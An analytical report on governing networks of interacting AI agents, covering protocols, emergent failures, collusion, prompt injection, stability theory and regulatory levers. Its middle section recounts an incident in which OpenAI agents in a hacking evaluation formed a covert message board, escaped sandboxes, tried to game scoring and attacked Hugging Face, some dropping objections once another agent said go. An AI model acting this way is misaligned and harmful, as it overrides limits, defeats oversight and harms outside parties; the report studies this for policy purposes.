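# Regulating networks of interacting AI agents whose collective behaviour cannot be predicted

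## AI agents, the networks they form and who governs them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan, act through tools, observe the results and repeat the cycle with limited human direction. Companies and individuals now use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and buy goods. These agents interact when one reads what another wrote, takes over a task from it or competes with it for a sale. An agent network is a set of agents that can affect one another's information or actions, regardless of who runs them.

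Each agent involves up to three parties. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer puts the agent into use, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A bank that runs its own agent on a purchased model is both deployer and principal. Regulating networks of agents is a young subject, partly because most safety work so far has dealt with one AI system at a time. A network can go wrong even when every agent in it works as its deployer intended.

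### The loop and the tools

Most present agents run on large language models, which on their own take in text, return text and stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describe the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model drafts a plan for making progress on the task. Surrounding software carries out the next step with a tool, then feeds the outcome back to the model as new input, and the model revises the plan. An agent told to find a hotel near a conference might look up the dates, find the nearest hotel full, widen the search and book another. Each action depends on the outcome of the one before, so the deployer cannot write down the full sequence beforehand. (Words such as "plan" or "collude" describe patterns in what the software does. They do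 not imply that it understands or intends anything.)

An agent's tools limit what it can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which make changes such as editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. An agent with only perception and reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot transfer money from an account. From a collection of 177,436 publicly available tools, Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a proxy for use, since Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools.

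### How agents connect

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Some links are messages. Others go through something the agents share, such as a folder, a calendar, a code repository or a web page, and people overlook these because nobody set them up as links. If two colleagues each have an assistant that edits the team calendar, those assistants form a small network even though they cannot message each other. The calendar is their shared environment, the general term for the platform, market, protocol, repository or part of the web through which agents interact.

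Two technical standards now carry much of the deliberate traffic. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data, and the AI developer Anthropic set it out in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The owner of a service runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the service's tools in a standard format, and any compatible agent can connect and call them. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), an agent preparing its user for a meeting checks the calendar, then searches recent chat messages and emails, then opens documents in online storage, all through MCP. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* describes a public registry where agents and their users can find servers.

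A directory of this kind is also a link, because whoever adds a tool to it changes what other people's agents can do. Developers increasingly build tools with AI help. Stein detected such help in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

Agent2Agent (A2A), the other standard, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a standard format. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that any other agent can look up the card and hand over a task without a human arranging the exchange. The agents cooperate without revealing their memory, internal logic or tools, which IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents as a benefit for privacy and trade secrets. This opacity also makes it harder for outsiders to work out why an exchange went wrong.

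### One purchase, three sources of text

Suppose a man tells his agent to buy a quiet washing machine for under £500. The agent reads a review site and compares listings. Some of the reviews come from other customers' agents, which post a few lines after each delivery and pad them out with phrases from the product page. The seller's agent tracks which wording sells and has learned that "quiet" does, so it adds the word to the listing and raises the price slightly. Customers' agents then repeat the word in their next reviews. The buyer's agent now finds a listing and forty reviews that all call the machine quiet, although nobody has measured the noise. It treats them as separate pieces of evidence and pays the higher price.

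No agent in this case malfunctioned or received a dishonest instruction. The problem arose because each agent's output stays in the environment, where the next agent takes it as fact. Writers on the subject call this an information ecosystem because the agents depend on information that other agents leave behind.

The washing machine example is hypothetical, but something similar has happened. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Gradient Institute's work, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent made up a contact list and asked a second to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted, and all of them dropped their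 work to recover it, even as humans repeatedly told them there had never been a list. This single case, in which little was at stake, shows that a made-up list and an empty file can be enough to divert a group of agents, but not how often such things happen.

Outsiders can exploit the same route on purpose. A prompt injection is text planted where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

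### Emergent behaviour and three kinds of failure

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole network that arises from interaction and is not specified in, or visible from, any single agent. This definition follows *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, which excludes effects that simply add up. If ten thousand agents each send one request to a booking site and the site goes down, the failure is not emergent, because it could have been predicted by adding up the requests. The survey's standard example of emergence is a termite colony, which builds a mound that no single termite could. Another example dates from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million.

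To sort the failures, Hammond and colleagues look at whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate, and at how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In an experiment for the survey, one copy of an older OpenAI model was trained on the American practice of pulling right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian practice of pulling left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention is safe if everyone follows it, so testing one model alone would not have revealed the problem. The survey predicts that this kind of failure will become less common as models get better at communicating.

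It does not make the same prediction about conflict, which it defines more broadly than everyday speech does. Conflict covers any case in which agents with partly different objectives reach a result that they could have improved for at least one of them without making any of the others worse off. An assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later, serves that user well, but if everyone's assistant did this, nobody could book dinner. A more capable assistant would book the tables faster, so progress in AI may make conflict worse.

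Collusion is cooperation between parties that society wants to compete, and it harms people outside the group. The best-known evidence concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, according to the 2020 version of the study that Hammond and colleagues cite. Reid and colleagues give roughly 36% for markets with two or three competitors. The algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which the parties settle on an outcome that harms others without agreeing to do so. These were not language-model agents, although Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which such agents also arrive at inflated prices.

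The phantom contact list does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because the agents involved were gullible and the survey treats failures caused by incompetence or weak security separately, as risk factors.

### Three governance tiers

How much anyone can do about such failures depends on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into tiers by the minimum level of shared governance that applies to any two interacting agents.

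Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when coding agents work on a private codebase or other agents run a help desk for staff. The organisation can inspect, change or stop any of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. The main worries are garbled handoffs between agents and errors that spread within the network.

Federated governance begins when several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, whose rules they have all accepted by agreement or by signing a platform's terms. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot control the others', and the agents now serve principals with different goals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because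 a shared framework covers both countries. For agents, the equivalent would include conditions of entry, a way to settle disputes, and common systems for identity and messaging.

No common authority exists in open environments. An agent on the public web may deal with a counterparty that nobody can vouch for. The agent's deployer can restrict it to a few narrow actions or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely in place.

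Each tier adds to the risks of the one before and leaves the deployer with less control. The scheme is useful because it directs attention to authority rather than technical design, but a deployer can easily misjudge its own position. Reid and colleagues warn of a company that builds a service agent for human customers and classifies it under singular governance. If a customer then sends an agent of their own, the network includes a member that the company does not control, even though the company has changed nothing. Similarly, in the washing machine example, a marketplace's terms may bind both the buyer's agent and the seller's, but if the review site lies outside those terms, part of the network is open.

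### Deployment in late 2026

Systems of deliberately connected agents are still rare. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns. Inside organisations, agents write code, do research and manage schedules, and a human or an automatic test checks the result. Externally, organisations use tightly restricted agents that extract information from submitted documents or answer queries using a handbook. Some of these systems have several components, but often only one is active at a time. Commercial coding agents are the exception, because they start helper agents that work in parallel. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of organisations and present their findings as a snapshot.

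The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A and has an interest in promoting it, reports wider use. It says that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it already runs in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside other companies' apps, which looks like a very large federated network in the terms above. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) already gave the figure of more than 150 in April. The figure counts the protocol's supporters, not the agents communicating through it.

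Connections between agents and tools have grown much faster. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that tool calls by ChatGPT users through MCP reached 98 times their January level by August. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits above 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Through each of these connections, agents with different owners may come to read and write the same data.

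Consumer agents are the least governed part of these networks. Programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes pursue open-ended requests with considerable freedom, and no compliance department oversees their users. They have started to use companies' services as "customers", and the companies may not recognise them as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 leading agents (12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms) and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI. Nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so agents from rival firms may well share a flaw. The index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries.

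There is less evidence of harm from AI agents than of their growth. In March 2026, Stein described the risks that arise from deploying agents at large scale as mostly theoretical. Four months later, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

### The regulator's problem

Laws impose requirements on products, firms and people. An authority can recall a defective product or fine a firm that breaks a rule, and a court can order a careless person to pay compensation. These measures depend on someone being able to find the defect, breach or carelessness in a particular product, firm or person.

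Assigning liability for harm caused by a network of AI agents may fail in two ways. First, liability often depends on whether a person took reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues point out that possibly neither the developer nor the user is liable if neither intended the harm or should have expected it. Courts have said little so far about what either should expect of an agent. Second, even if someone is answerable for every agent, the harm still has to be divided among those parties. Existing doctrine can help with this, but only when someone is responsible. Joint and several liability, for instance, lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties.

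The Department of Industry, Science and Resources states that none of the failures are entirely new, but further down the same page it says that agents bring "an entirely new set of risks". The first statement is more accurate, because regulators have long experience with collective harms such as cartels, bank runs and overfishing. But that experience is with people, who act at human speed, differ from one another and fear dismissal or a fine. Agents can act too fast for anyone to intervene, thousands may be copies of a single design, and an agent's identity may disappear when its task ends. A regulator could inspect the buyer's agent, the seller's agent and the review site in turn and find no breach in any of them, even though together they caused harm.

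## Judging how far collective behaviour can be predicted

When an inspection of every agent finds no fault, a regulator needs to know how much anyone could have learned about the network beforehand. People usually call such networks "unpredictable", but the word covers several largely unrelated problems. Running the system and observing it removes some of the uncertainty, though some returns every time a deployer upgrades a model. A regulator can also know a good deal about where a network is weak and how it is likely to fail without being able to predict what any agent will do next.

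### Four obstacles to prediction

One obstacle to prediction is what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he applies the term to a large-scale property that follows from a system's starting state, its rules and whatever enters from outside, but that can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square that is off comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. One pattern of five squares takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Every run comes out the same because nothing in the game is random, yet nobody could tell that number from looking at the rules and the five squares.

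*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the single components. Bedau's definition suits a regulator better, because under it investigators can still reconstruct afterwards, step by step, how a harm came about. It also implies a remedy, which is to run the system before releasing it. Testing of this kind is limited, because a company can run a copy of its own agents but nobody can copy the open web with everyone else's agents on it.

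Small differences are a separate obstacle to prediction. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Within a couple of simulated months, the new weather had nothing in common with the old. Simulation cannot overcome this problem because nobody can measure the real starting point precisely enough. Small differences are common in agent networks, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and a slow connection can change which agent acts first. In the washing machine case, the word "quiet" might spread or disappear depending on which review the next agent read. It is therefore sensible to run such a system many times and report the spread of results.

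Agents and their deployers react to rules, which makes their collective behaviour harder to predict. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulated parties adapt to a rule as they would to any other feature of their surroundings. A company might split a "high-risk" system into modules that each fall below the threshold, so that compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. The working paper relies on the general theory of complex systems and does not measure how often this happens. With agents, it could happen quickly. If a marketplace deletes "quiet" from every listing that lacks a noise test, a seller's agent may discover by trial and error that "whisper-soft" sells just as well, even if nobody decided to evade the rule.

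Finally, the agents in a network can change. A deployer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while keeping its name, tools and permissions, and the agent's track record then comes from a model it no longer uses. A better model may also make some failures less likely and others more likely, for example by reducing miscoordination but increasing conflict.

These distinctions help a regulator assess a company's claim that nobody could have foreseen an accident. If the behaviour was weakly emergent, the regulator can ask whether the company ever ran the agents together. A single run would have revealed little about a system in which small differences matter, and a test done before the last model upgrade may be weak evidence of how the system behaved after it.

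### Limits that a growing network can cross

Some predictions survive all this, and an old result from ecology shows what they look like. In 1972 most ecologists believed that rich ecosystems, with many species and many links between them, were steadier than poor ones. Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, tested the idea mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?*

He imagined a system of *S* parts at rest. Left alone, each part returns to its resting level after a disturbance, at a rate that May set to 1. Any part influences any other with probability *C*. The strength of each influence is random, as likely to push up as down, with a typical size of *s* (its standard deviation). May asked whether a small disturbance to such a system dies away or grows. For large systems, he found, it almost surely dies away if

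*s* × √(*SC*) < 1

and almost surely grows if the left side is above 1. "Almost surely" means that the probability approaches certainty as *S* increases. In small systems the boundary is blurred.

Each part receives about *SC* influences. Some push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel, and their combined force grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable as long as that force is weaker than each part's own tendency to return to rest.

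Suppose that *C* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2. In a system of 200 parts, each part receives about 20 influences. The square root of 20 is 4.47, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives 0.89, which is below 1, so the system is stable. With 300 parts the result is 1.10, and a disturbance spreads even though no individual part has become worse. The limit is 250 parts, where each receives 25 influences and the product is exactly 1. Halving the number of links doubles the limit to 500 parts, while halving their strength quadruples it to 1,000.

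May's formula is not a model of language-model agents, and a regulator would have no sound basis for using it to license networks of up to 249 agents. Nobody has measured *s* for such agents, and its value would not stay fixed if they had. The formula covers only small disturbances around an equilibrium, which many agent networks never reach. A stable outcome can also be a bad one, as with the high petrol prices in Germany.

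The most serious mismatch is that May's analysis assumes independent influences, which partly cancel, whereas agents that run on the same model tend to push in the same direction. If every influence in the example had strength 0.2 and pointed the same way, the influences would add up, and the limit would fall from 250 parts to about 50. May's finding that a network can cross a limit simply by growing still applies. A safety test on 200 agents is therefore weak evidence about how 2,000 will behave, even if all the agents are identical.

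Experiments have also found a different kind of threshold in language-model agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had between 24 and 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, the software paired two agents at random, and each picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Agents could remember only their own last few rounds, and the instructions did not mention that they belonged to a larger group.

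The populations nevertheless settled on a single name. They also favoured some names over others, even where an agent tested alone showed no preference. This bias is a form of weak emergence that a regulator can recognise, but inspecting individual agents would miss it. The researchers then added agents that always gave the same alternative name. These committed agents changed nothing until there were enough of them, at which point they brought the whole population over to their name.

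The number of unyielding agents needed to replace a convention depended on the underlying model and on the convention, so there is no universal figure to write into a rule. A naming game is also very simple, because agents are rewarded only for matching. Regulators can still look for small groups of agents that never change their choice, perhaps because one party controls them all. Such a group may be able to set a convention for all the other agents. A larger group is more dangerous, and the danger may not increase gradually with size.

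### Whether agents pick up one another's habits

It is harder to say whether this happens outside the laboratory. The best place to look has been Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, where two teams studied roughly the same few weeks and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of activity by 148,335 agents, including just over a million posts. The researchers took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped the posts in each by similarity of meaning, and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 communities (69%), at least one group did. Agents also objected when others broke with local custom. On 9 February 2026 the platform received 356,389 near-identical posts from a token-trading scheme, 96% of everything agents posted that day. These posts reached 47 of the 160 communities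 that had nothing to do with such trading. Across those 160 communities, 886 posts discussed the influx in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, including some in communities the influx never reached.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether individual agents changed. They divided each agent's posts into successive batches and checked whether each batch was more like the most popular posts in the previous batch and less like the least popular. They then repeated the calculation with shuffled votes to see what chance alone would produce, and the results were almost the same. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it, and no agents kept a leading position for long. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents interact without influencing each other.

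The studies can both be right, because members of a community can share a norm without having learned it there. Feng and colleagues measured whether posts in the same community resemble each other. If people set up token-trading agents and those agents all join a token-trading community, their posts will look alike from the first day. In the same data, 86% of agents took part in only one community, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

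The teams also seem to disagree about approval because they measured different things. Feng and colleagues report that agents post more after their most popular post, while Li and colleagues find that popularity does not steer what agents write about. The first finding is open to doubt, because an agent whose most popular post happened to come early will have most of its posts after it, whether or not the votes had any effect.

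Moltbook is also difficult to treat as a society of independent agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the platform's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The platform had no way to check whether an account acted autonomously. Some of the apparent norms may therefore be one person's instructions repeated across many accounts.

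De Marzo and colleagues did find a stable pattern in how commenting slows as a post ages. They followed 184,909 active agents from the platform's launch in January to 6 October 2026, through nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. A few posts attracted huge discussions and most attracted very little. The rate of new comments was roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post drew comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Posts from February to August all followed nearly the same curve, even as the number of agents active each week fell from 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

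The same curve fits human discussion on Twitter, which suggests that it depends more on how attention works on such platforms than on who is posting. On Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook copies, upvotes grow in proportion to comments, whereas on Moltbook a post with twice as many comments gets only about 1.7 times as many upvotes. Someone policing Moltbook with rules of thumb from Reddit would predict most of the overall patterns correctly but not this one, and they could not predict which post will be popular next week.

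Together, the naming game and the Moltbook studies suggest that agents are more likely to form common conventions when they gain something by it. In the game, agents earned points for matching each other. On Moltbook, an agent had little to gain by writing like its neighbours, and few seem to have done so. A regulator should probably worry more about whether agents have a reason to coordinate, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, than about how many can talk to each other.

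### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into software in a prescribed way and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). None of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises were probably impossible by the prescribed route.

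The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise noticed that it could leave notes in an internal software store that other agents also used, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

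The agents were looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Many could already produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they had inferred from a published paper about the exercises that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The program made no such check, and this mistaken inference redirected hundreds of agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they could have handed in the strings days earlier and that the attack did not improve their scores.

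The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One issued roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to sacrifice their own exercises in experiments for the common good. The agents invented ways to reserve shared equipment, to veto each other's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, to sign messages. Their coordination sometimes failed, as when agents overwrote one another's files or ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan and left about 40 seconds for anyone to object.

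More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated took part in it. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and added "We won't", and some agents tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent stopped because Hugging Face was outside its instructions, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first carried on as though someone in authority had given permission.

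Accounts of the incident give several dates for its discovery because Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the source, found out separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, states that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Wijk and colleagues date the lockout of the remaining agents to Monday 13 July, so Hugging Face most likely detected the intrusion that day. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, by which time agents had also taken control of part of its research network. OpenAI linked this to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed the link publicly on the 21st. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was the source when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled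 and was told they already had been.

OpenAI governed all of these agents, an arrangement the Gradient Institute's scheme calls singular governance. The operator should have the most control in this tier, yet OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after the victim did.

The evidence is unusually rich but has gaps. OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators would cover, agreed their seven questions with them and could redact their report. The investigators state that they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues warn that these assistants made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. The counts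 of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but descriptions of what the attackers were "trying" to do deserve more caution.

### What could have been foreseen

Something close to a repeat of the experiment happened by accident. According to OpenAI, agents in training had started a message board in the same software store on 12 May, and by 26 May they had found a way to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity crashed the store. Engineers closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the store, which wiped the board. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again, and that evening one of them started the main board, using a different method and without knowing about the earlier ones.

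By early July, anybody who had seen the first board and understood it could have predicted this kind of failure. The repeat was not fully independent. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which some agents were allowed to cooperate, and it found that unauthorised messages became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. But this makes the second board easier to predict, because the agents' training had made such behaviour more likely before the tests began.

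Someone reading the test plan beforehand could also have identified three weak points in an afternoon, without running anything. The sandboxes were separate, but all of them could reach the same store. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so if one copy took up an idea, hundreds were likely to do the same. Finally, 22% of the exercises were ones that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

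The course of events was harder to predict. Hugging Face became a target after one agent came across a restricted dataset there and asked whether anybody had a password. Even the way the agents organised the board could have turned out differently. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and the practice spread. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but could not establish what it was. The attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and nobody knows how far it would have gone if the others had kept running.

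Other researchers had described the general pattern before it occurred. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues examined the dangers of an imagined electricity grid run by AI agents, including herding, tacit collusion and agents developing their own communication. They could hardly have foreseen the details of the later case, which involved a software store and a hacking test. A regulator can use such a list to learn what to guard against, but not to predict when or where it will happen.

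### Ordinary security as an explanation

A sceptic might reply that nothing here requires a new kind of regulation. On this view, OpenAI ran dangerous software in a poorly secured container, ignored the alarms and suffered the consequences, which any competent security officer would have predicted.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know this. The company had run the tests without protections that it applies to its public products. When it later ran a similar test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had also not switched on its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.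 Hugging Face said the intrusion matched a scenario that the industry had been forecasting.

The claim about the monitors deserves less weight because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident, and the independent investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. More generally, hindsight makes the sceptic's case look stronger than it is. One of the three investigators, who works on such risks professionally, published an essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI had also tested the sandboxes, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

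A conventional security review would have missed part of what happened even if everyone had done their job, because reviewers typically ask what one intruder could do from inside one sandbox. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of that progress depended on agents ruining their own chances in order to produce information for others. A test of a single agent would have underestimated the danger and overestimated how firmly an agent keeps to its scruples once another agent tells it to go ahead.

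The sceptic's explanation covers even less outside this incident. Better security would not have helped with the German petrol stations, where prices rose without anyone breaking into anything, or in the washing machine case, where every agent used the access it was supposed to have.

In the case of the Hugging Face attack, the objection is a fair criticism of OpenAI but not a good reason to leave agent networks unregulated. If ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the damage, a regulator could have required them without predicting the attack. It would have been reasonable to expect OpenAI to know that its agents had already found a way to talk to each other and to ask what they might do with it, but not to predict that the target would be Hugging Face.

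## Choosing where to apply pressure

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it ran all of them. Most agent networks have no single operator, so a regulator has to decide whom to approach and what to ask for. A lever is a point where an outside party can change how a network behaves, together with the means of doing so. One example is a law that makes marketplaces check who runs each seller's agent.

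### Seven parties and five tests

Besides developers and deployers, a regulator can approach the users who give agents their tasks, the cloud and compute providers that rent out the machines, and the maintainers of protocols such as MCP and A2A. It can also approach the platforms and marketplaces where agents meet, and the payment networks that move the money when an agent buys something.

To choose among them, a regulator can ask how much of the network each party touches, how few parties of its kind there are, how fast it can act, how easily others can get around it and whether it could undo the intervention. People may be able to get around a developer, for instance, by downloading an open-weight model and running it outside the developer's control. Reversibility matters more here than in most regulation, because regulators cannot fully predict how an unpredictable network will respond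 to an intervention. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

| Lever | How much of the network it touches | How few there are | How fast they can act | How easily others bypass it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Most of it | Few | Hours to block an account, months to retrain a model | Fairly easily, with open-weight models | Partly: withdrawing a model disrupts all its deployers |
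| Cloud and compute providers | Much of it, but with little view of what agents do | Few large ones | Hours | Fairly easily, with another host or private machines | Partly: a shutdown also hits lawful services |
| Protocol maintainers | All agents that use the protocol | Very few | Months or years | Easily, through old versions or ordinary web pages | Poorly, once companies have built it in |
| Platforms and marketplaces | Everything on the platform, nothing outside it | Few large ones, many small ones | Minutes to days | With difficulty, if agents need that platform | Well |
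| Payment networks | Only agents that buy or sell | Very few | Hours to days | With some difficulty, through other ways to pay | Well |
| Deployers | Their own agents | Many thousands | At once, if they know of the problem | Easily, if nobody can identify them | Well |
| Users | Their own agents | Millions | Slowly, as a group | Easily | Well |

Applying pressure to developers could reach many agents through a few companies. Nearly all leading agents rely on three model families, so changes at three companies would affect most of these agents.

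Platforms reach fewer agents but can watch them at work. Hugging Face locked the attackers out a week before OpenAI knew that they were its own agents. Hugging Face didn't need to know who had sent them, because it could see that they were not authorized to be there. The attack had largely faded by the time of the lockout, so the case is better evidence that platforms can act than that the lockout did much good.

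Payment networks make it unusually easy to see when an agent is acting, but only when it makes a payment. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay came to Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. A regulator could build on these systems to limit what unidentified agents spend, but the limit would not affect an agent that only posts reviews.

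There are very few protocol maintainers, but a standard works only if others adopt it. The maintainers of A2A could add a compulsory field that names an agent's principal, but deployers might stay on the old version. If thousands of companies did build the field into their software and it was badly designed, removing it would take years.

### Why some levers move more than others

Donella Meadows, an American systems analyst, ranked twelve kinds of intervention in her essay *Leverage Points* (1999). She put numbers, such as tax rates and legal limits, at the bottom, though she thought they took up nearly all of people's attention. Delays and feedback loops rank higher, followed in ascending order by information flows (who gets to know what), rules, the power to change a system's structure, and the system's goals. The top two are the assumptions behind a system and people's ability to step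 outside them.

Her best-known example of an information flow is a story about identical houses. Some had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall, where the residents saw it every day. The houses with the meter in the hall used about 30% less electricity at the same price.

In the washing machine case, a marketplace could intervene at several of these places. Limiting each agent to ten reviews a day changes a number. Showing beside every review whether anyone measured the noise changes the information that buyers' agents read. Ranking machines by measured noise, rather than by how often the word "quiet" appears, changes what sellers' agents are rewarded for, which is close to changing a goal. Meadows based her ranking of places to intervene on experience and called it tentative. She also warned that systems resist change more strongly near the top of it.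 A marketplace would probably accept a posting limit readily but strongly resist changes to its ranking formula.

Research on networks gives a more exact reason to look for well-connected points. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) studied networks in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Removing the best-connected 5% of nodes doubled the average number of steps between those that remained, while removing 5% at random hardly changed it.

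A small calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a network has 1,000 agents, linked at random. Ten hubs have 200 links each, and the other 990 agents have two each. The hubs then hold 2,000 of the 3,980 link ends, or 50.25%. A message that travels along a random link arrives at a hub about half the time, and the hub can pass it to 199 others. Otherwise it arrives at an ordinary agent, which can pass it to one. On average, the number of agents to which the message can go next is

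0.5025 × 199 + 0.4975 × 1 ≈ 100.5

A message can spread widely if this average, multiplied by the probability that an agent passes the message on, is above 1. Here a probability of 1% is just enough. Shutting down ten agents at random lowers the average to about 99.5. Shutting down the ten hubs lowers it to about 0.5, because the ordinary agents lose half their links. The message then dies out even if every remaining agent that receives it passes it on.

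The hubs in a real agent network are often services that agents use, rather than agents themselves. On Moltbook, no agents kept a leading position for long, so a list of influential accounts would soon have been out of date, but the platform itself remained a hub. In the Hugging Face incident, the hub was a software store. Hubs also carry most of the useful traffic, so a regulator will usually want to change what passes through a hub rather than shut it down.

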